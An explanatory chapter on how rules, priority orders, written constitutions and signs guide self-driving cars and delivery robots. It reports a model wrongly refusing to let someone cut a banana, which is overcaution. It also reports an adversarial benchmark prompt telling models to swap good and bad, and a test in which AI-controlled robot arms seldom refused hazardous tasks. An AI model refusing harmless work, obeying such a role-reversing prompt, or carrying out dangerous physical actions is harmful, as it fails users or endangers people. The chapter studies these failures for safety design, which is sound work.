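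Live data can keep a map current. In the United States, the Work Zone Data Exchange gives road agencies a common format for publishing roadworks, including their location, their dates and which lanes are closed. In the earlier example of a closed freeway lane, one stretch in a thousand was closed, and a car that detected a row of cones could be only 49% sure of a closure. Suppose the car now receives a data feed that lists 90% of closures. Half of the feed's entries are wrong at any given moment, perhaps because the crew finished early. On a listed stretch, the car starts from a probability of 0.5, and detecting the cones raises it to

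0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.999.

On an unlisted stretch, the starting probability is only about one in ten thousand, and detecting the same cones gives

0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09.

A correct entry in the feed makes the car almost certain that people are in the lane, but a missing entry, for instance at a crash that happened five minutes ago, makes the cones weaker evidence. The car then estimates only a 9% chance, which is still a good reason to slow down. If the designers had set the threshold for slowing down at 20%, though, adding the feed would make the car drive into closures it used to avoid.

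### Traffic rules in order of priority

Traffic law seems easy to state because someone has already written it down. A car can't apply most of it, though, until somebody adds numbers. Rule 126 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers to leave enough space to stop safely. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns this into a formula:

safe distance = base stopping distance × max(traffic, visibility, road, vehicle).

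Each factor in the brackets rises as conditions get worse, and the formula uses only the largest one. The Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 23 meters at 30 mph. If a wet road has a factor of 2 and fog has a factor of 1.5, the car should keep 46 meters away on a wet road, whether or not there is fog. Multiplying the two factors would give 69 meters in fog. Neither Rule 126 nor the road itself shows which calculation is right.

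Rules also conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy handled these conflicts. In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is 0 if the outcome complies and higher the worse the violation. The designers then rank the rules, though they can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

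How a rule scores violations matters because a car sometimes has to break a rule. If the speed-limit rule scored every trip that went over 45 km/h as 1, a car that had exceeded the limit once could not improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how long the car is over the limit.

Censi and colleagues tested two orders of priority for a self-driving car with a stationary vehicle in its lane. Both ranked getting past the vehicle above keeping clear of it and above staying in the lane. When keeping clear ranked above staying in the lane, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. When those two were reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

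A slow cyclist is a harder case because waiting behind one is a real option. Suppose a car 1.9 meters wide comes up behind a cyclist in a lane 3.5 meters wide with a solid center line. The cyclist takes up the meter nearest the kerb, and the car should leave a gap of 1.5 meters when passing.

| Option | Shortfall in the gap | Distance over the line | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | Yes |
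| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.9 m | 0 | No |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.9 m | No |

Avoiding collisions comes first, so the car can't cross the line when another car is coming. The next table shows what the car does under four rankings of the remaining rules.

| Order of priority | Road clear | Car coming |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, gap, line | Crosses the line | Squeezes past |
| Progress, line, gap | Squeezes past | Squeezes past |
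| Gap, line, progress | Waits | Waits |
| Gap, progress, line | Crosses the line | Waits |

Only the last order produces what a considerate driver would do in both cases. The first order works for a parked van on an empty road, but with oncoming traffic it would send the self-driving car past a cyclist with 60 cm to spare. All four orders are compatible with the same lane, line and cyclist, so designers have to choose which one the car follows.

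Crossing the line may also be legal. The Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white center line, if it is safe and necessary, to pass a stationary vehicle or a cyclist traveling at 10 mph or less. Many US states let drivers cross the center line to get around an obstruction if they give way to oncoming traffic. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how to encode such provisions as base rules with layers of exceptions, so that software can determine whether a violation is justified. An exception can be narrower than a priority order. If the cyclist were traveling at 12 mph, the last priority order in the table would still send the car over the line, but the British exception would no longer apply.

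A strict ranking also leaves out proportion. If passing distance ranks above progress, a car that could leave only 1.49 meters would have to follow the cyclist for miles. Adding up weighted penalties avoids this, but someone has to decide how many seconds of delay should count as much as a centimeter of passing distance.

The best order can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may drive against traffic because progress ranks above the rules of the road. At a busy junction, making the car's intentions clear to others may deserve a higher priority than usual.

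NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. They also argue that engineers shouldn't choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. One of their examples, in which a car can't avoid a collision, shows why. A rulebook that put "not at fault" first kept the car in its lane, where it hit an oncoming vehicle. Swerving into another vehicle would have given it more distance to brake and a slower impact.

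### Constraints in plain language

The manager of an office building is unlikely to write a rulebook, but could write "keep to the right in the corridors". Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NORM-Nav*, built a system that turns sentences like this into costs on a robot's map:

1. A language model converts each sentence into four items: an object, the side to pass or keep to, a speed, and whether the robot may drive over or through the object.
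2. Software finds the object in the camera image, and a laser scanner measures where it is.
3. The system adds costs from 0 to 255 to a map of the surrounding 10 × 10 meters. For "keep left", the cost rises from 0 at the left edge of the road to 255 at the right edge.
4. An ordinary route planner finds the cheapest path, and a separate map sets the speed.

The researchers compared the system with three others. A trial counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal and followed every instruction.

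| Task | NORM-Nav | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a region, such as a crosswalk | 90% | 60% |
| Avoid a region, such as grass | 90% | 60% |
| Go through something that only looks solid to the scanner | 80% | 70% |
| All of these together | 90% | 30% |

Every figure is a multiple of 10%, so there may have been only about ten trials per task. That would explain how the system did better on the combined task than on one of its parts. But its 60-point advantage on the combined task is too large to be mostly luck. In a demonstration, a real robot drove through a curtain that its scanner had registered as an obstacle, and it passed a manhole cover on the left as instructed.

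The format lets a manager specify only side, speed and passability. That is enough for "walk slowly near the car", but not for "let people out of the lift first" or "only until six o'clock". Somebody also has to think of each instruction. The experiments test whether a robot can follow a stated constraint, not whether it would have kept off the grass without one.

### Written rules for robots

More general rules can go into the text that a robot's language model receives with every request. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a set of such rules a constitution. At Google DeepMind, they generated constitutions from examples. Software added something risky, such as a small child or a chainsaw, to an ordinary picture from a robot's camera. A model then proposed good and bad instructions for the new scene and wrote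 a rule against the bad ones. Next, a language model looked for a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, amended the rule, and repeated this until it found no more such situations.

They tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable. They also ran an "adversarial" version, in which a prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution. These are some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, measured by agreement with people's judgments.

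| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| A short text about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| The best on average, with 128 amended rules | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Nearly all of the gain in average score, from 58.6% without a constitution to 84.3% with the best one, comes from the adversarial version. In normal use, almost 300,000 characters of rules did slightly worse than one short text. Detailed rules apparently add little to the judgment of a well-behaved model and are more useful as protection if something corrupts that judgment. The adversarial gain is also somewhat inflated, because without a constitution the researchers had to ask the model a different and vaguer question.

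Sermanet and colleagues give other reasons to write rules down. Small, fast models may lack the necessary knowledge, and people can read a text, edit it and cite a particular rule. Sites also need different rules, since a factory may want robots to freeze whenever people are near, while a hospital needs them to keep working.

They also report that a model in a live demonstration wrongly refused to let someone cut a banana, citing a rule about fragile items. They conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that a robot has to interpret its rules with common sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's problem applies here too, since a constitution has gaps for the same reasons that a contract does.

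Designers still have to state facts about the robot's own body, because common sense about people doesn't supply them. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models stated limits, such as a maximum of 10 kg per arm and 20 kg with both, and asked them to point to pictured objects that the robot could handle. The models violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. On written descriptions of accidents, the three best models identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the gap makes sense, since people have written much more about how they get hurt than about how grippers drop things.

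Stating a limit in words doesn't guarantee that a robot will respect it. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a test in which three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled real robot arms. In 300 trials of deliberately hazardous tasks, the systems explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model refusing one task. Where a mistake could injure someone, it is safer to build the limit into the machine, for example by using a motor too weak to crush a hand.

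Google DeepMind's newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a robot's planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *ARC* (2026) points out that such a test doesn't establish what a given robot is authorized to do at a given site. A model could get a perfect score and have no information about whether a particular hospital allows robots in its pharmacy.

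### Changing the place instead

The hospital could put that information on the pharmacy door. Road engineers have begun to make modest changes to roads for machines. Since 2023, the US manual of traffic signs and markings has included a part on automated vehicles. Its suggestions include wider lane lines on freeways and chevrons to mark gore areas, such as the one the Tesla in Mountain View mistook for a lane. These changes also help human drivers, so they are easy to justify even if self-driving cars turn out not to need them.

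Designers have less existing work to draw on for pavements and buildings than for roads. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 4448 series covers mobile robots in public areas. A shared standard could spare each city from negotiating separately with every robot company over speed, size and who gives way.

Qian and colleagues propose a system of signs for robots, in eight categories. Each sign's shape and color show its category, and a pictogram inside shows the action and what it applies to.

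| Category | Example of what a sign could mark |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | An object that robots must not grasp |
| Required action | A place where the robot must disinfect itself |
| Permission | A tool that robots may use |
| Hazard | A hot surface |
| Target or zone | Where to put down a load |
| Human-robot interaction | A handover point |
| Maintenance | Where to change a tool |
| Infrastructure | A charging station |

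Robots may need their own signs because existing ones are written for people and rarely show whether a robot may touch something. Hospital visitors don't need a notice about moving the wheelchairs parked by the entrance, but a robot tidying the lobby may, because it can't tell by looking at them whether it is allowed to move them. A sign on an object also stays with it when somebody moves it, unlike a map entry.

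Current robots would get limited use from the signs. Qian and colleagues drew them onto the camera image and told seven models to follow them, and the best model completed 65% of the tasks. Anyone could also print a permission sign, so a robot would need a way to verify it before relying on it, such as a code to check against the building's own list. A building with such a list may not need the sign. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that wider use would require tests with different robots, with people and alongside existing signs.

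Cost is another objection. Suppose that signs for an office building cost $2,000 to put up and save a delivery company $1 per robot delivery. At one delivery a day, the savings would take more than five years to cover the cost. The building's owner would also be paying for signs that save money only for the delivery company. The owner of a busy warehouse who also owns its robots would recover the money within weeks.

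Signs and lanes for robots can also make places worse for people. Hospital visitors already have too many signs to read, and robot signs would make the one for the emergency department harder to find. Robot lanes would be worse because they take space from people. An 80 cm lane on a 2-meter pavement would leave 1.2 meters, too little for a wheelchair user and someone with a pram to pass each other. Level paving and clear ramps help both people and robots, and seem a better use of the money.

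### Sorting the delivery robot's decisions

The delivery robot bases nearly all of its decisions on a combination of its surroundings, general knowledge and explicitly stated information. The table shows which of the three determines the robot's choice, assuming it has good sensors and a current vision-language model.

| Decision | What settles it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to cross the road now | The signal and the traffic | Read from the place |
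| How far to move aside for a walker | The width of the pavement and how local people pass each other | Read from the place |
| Where the lift queue ends | Where people are standing | Read from the place |
| Whether to drive between the cones | A row of cones closes the gaps in it | Known in general |
| Where to wait for the signal | Wheelchair users need the ramp | Known in general |
| Whether to let someone carrying heavy boxes into the lift first | Ordinary courtesy | Known in general |
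| Which side to pass people on | The convention of the country | Stated |
| Whether to go onto the road if the pavement is blocked | The law and the company's policy | Stated |
| Whether to cut through the park | A decision by the park's managers | Stated |
| Whether to use the staff door | The owner's permission | Stated |
| Whether to wait or leave when a police officer orders it away | Which instruction takes precedence | Stated |
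| Whether its wheels can cross the gap at the lift door | The size of its wheels | Stated |
| How long to keep video of the lobby | The law and the company's policy | Stated |

The robot could get some of these items from its surroundings instead of from its designers. It could learn which side to pass on by watching people for an hour, though stating the rule takes one line, and it could read the building owner's permission from a sign. But most of the items concern rights, responsibilities or the robot's own body, and better cameras or models would not supply them.

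### When a rule is worth writing

Designers can't write a rule for everything, so they need a way to choose. Suppose a fleet meets a situation N times a year. Without a rule the robots get it wrong at a rate e₀, and with a rule at a rate e₁. If each error costs C and the rule costs W a year to write and maintain, the rule is worth having when

N × (e₀ − e₁) × C > W.

The table applies this to a fleet that makes a million trips a year, with invented numbers.

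| Situation | Times a year | Error rate without and with a rule | Cost of an error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor while carrying coffee | 10,000 | 5%, 4% | $1 | $100 |
| Police cordon | 10 | 50%, 10% | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Lift that the owner reserves for people | 100,000 | 5%, 0.5% | $10 | $45,000 |
| Gap at a lift door that traps small wheels | 20,000 | 2%, 0.2% | $200 | $72,000 |

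If a rule costs $5,000, the last three are worth writing, but the first isn't. The wet floor is visible and common, mistakes about it cost little, and a language model already handles it fairly well.

The police cordon is worth a rule because an error there would be so serious. Its rarity makes N small, which reduces the rule's benefit, but also keeps e₀ high because the robot has little chance to learn from experience. If cordons occur once in 100,000 trips, a set of 10,000 recorded trips has about a 90% chance of containing none. A rare situation therefore deserves a rule when errors would be serious, and can otherwise be left to the model's general knowledge.

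The reserved lift is worth a rule because nothing visible shows that it is reserved. A better model may soon handle wet floors perfectly, which would make a rule about them a waste of money, but it would be no better at guessing the owner's unposted decision about the lift.

The gap at the lift door is visible, but people step over it without noticing. Models learn mostly from what people write and film, so they overlook such things too, as do robots that learn from human demonstrations. A robot's designers should therefore list how its body differs from a person's, such as in its wheels, weight, height and reach, and state what follows from each difference.

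The formula leaves out the effect of a rule on behavior that no rule covers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from economics, where schools that pay teachers by test scores get more test preparation and less of the creative work that nobody can measure. They apply this to driving, where a designer can easily reward a fast trip without crashes but struggles to reward making room for others. The delivery robot has the same problem if it loses points for every second of delay and none for making a pedestrian step aside. Designers who can't measure courtesy reliably may do better to reduce the penalty for lateness, even though lateness is easy to measure.
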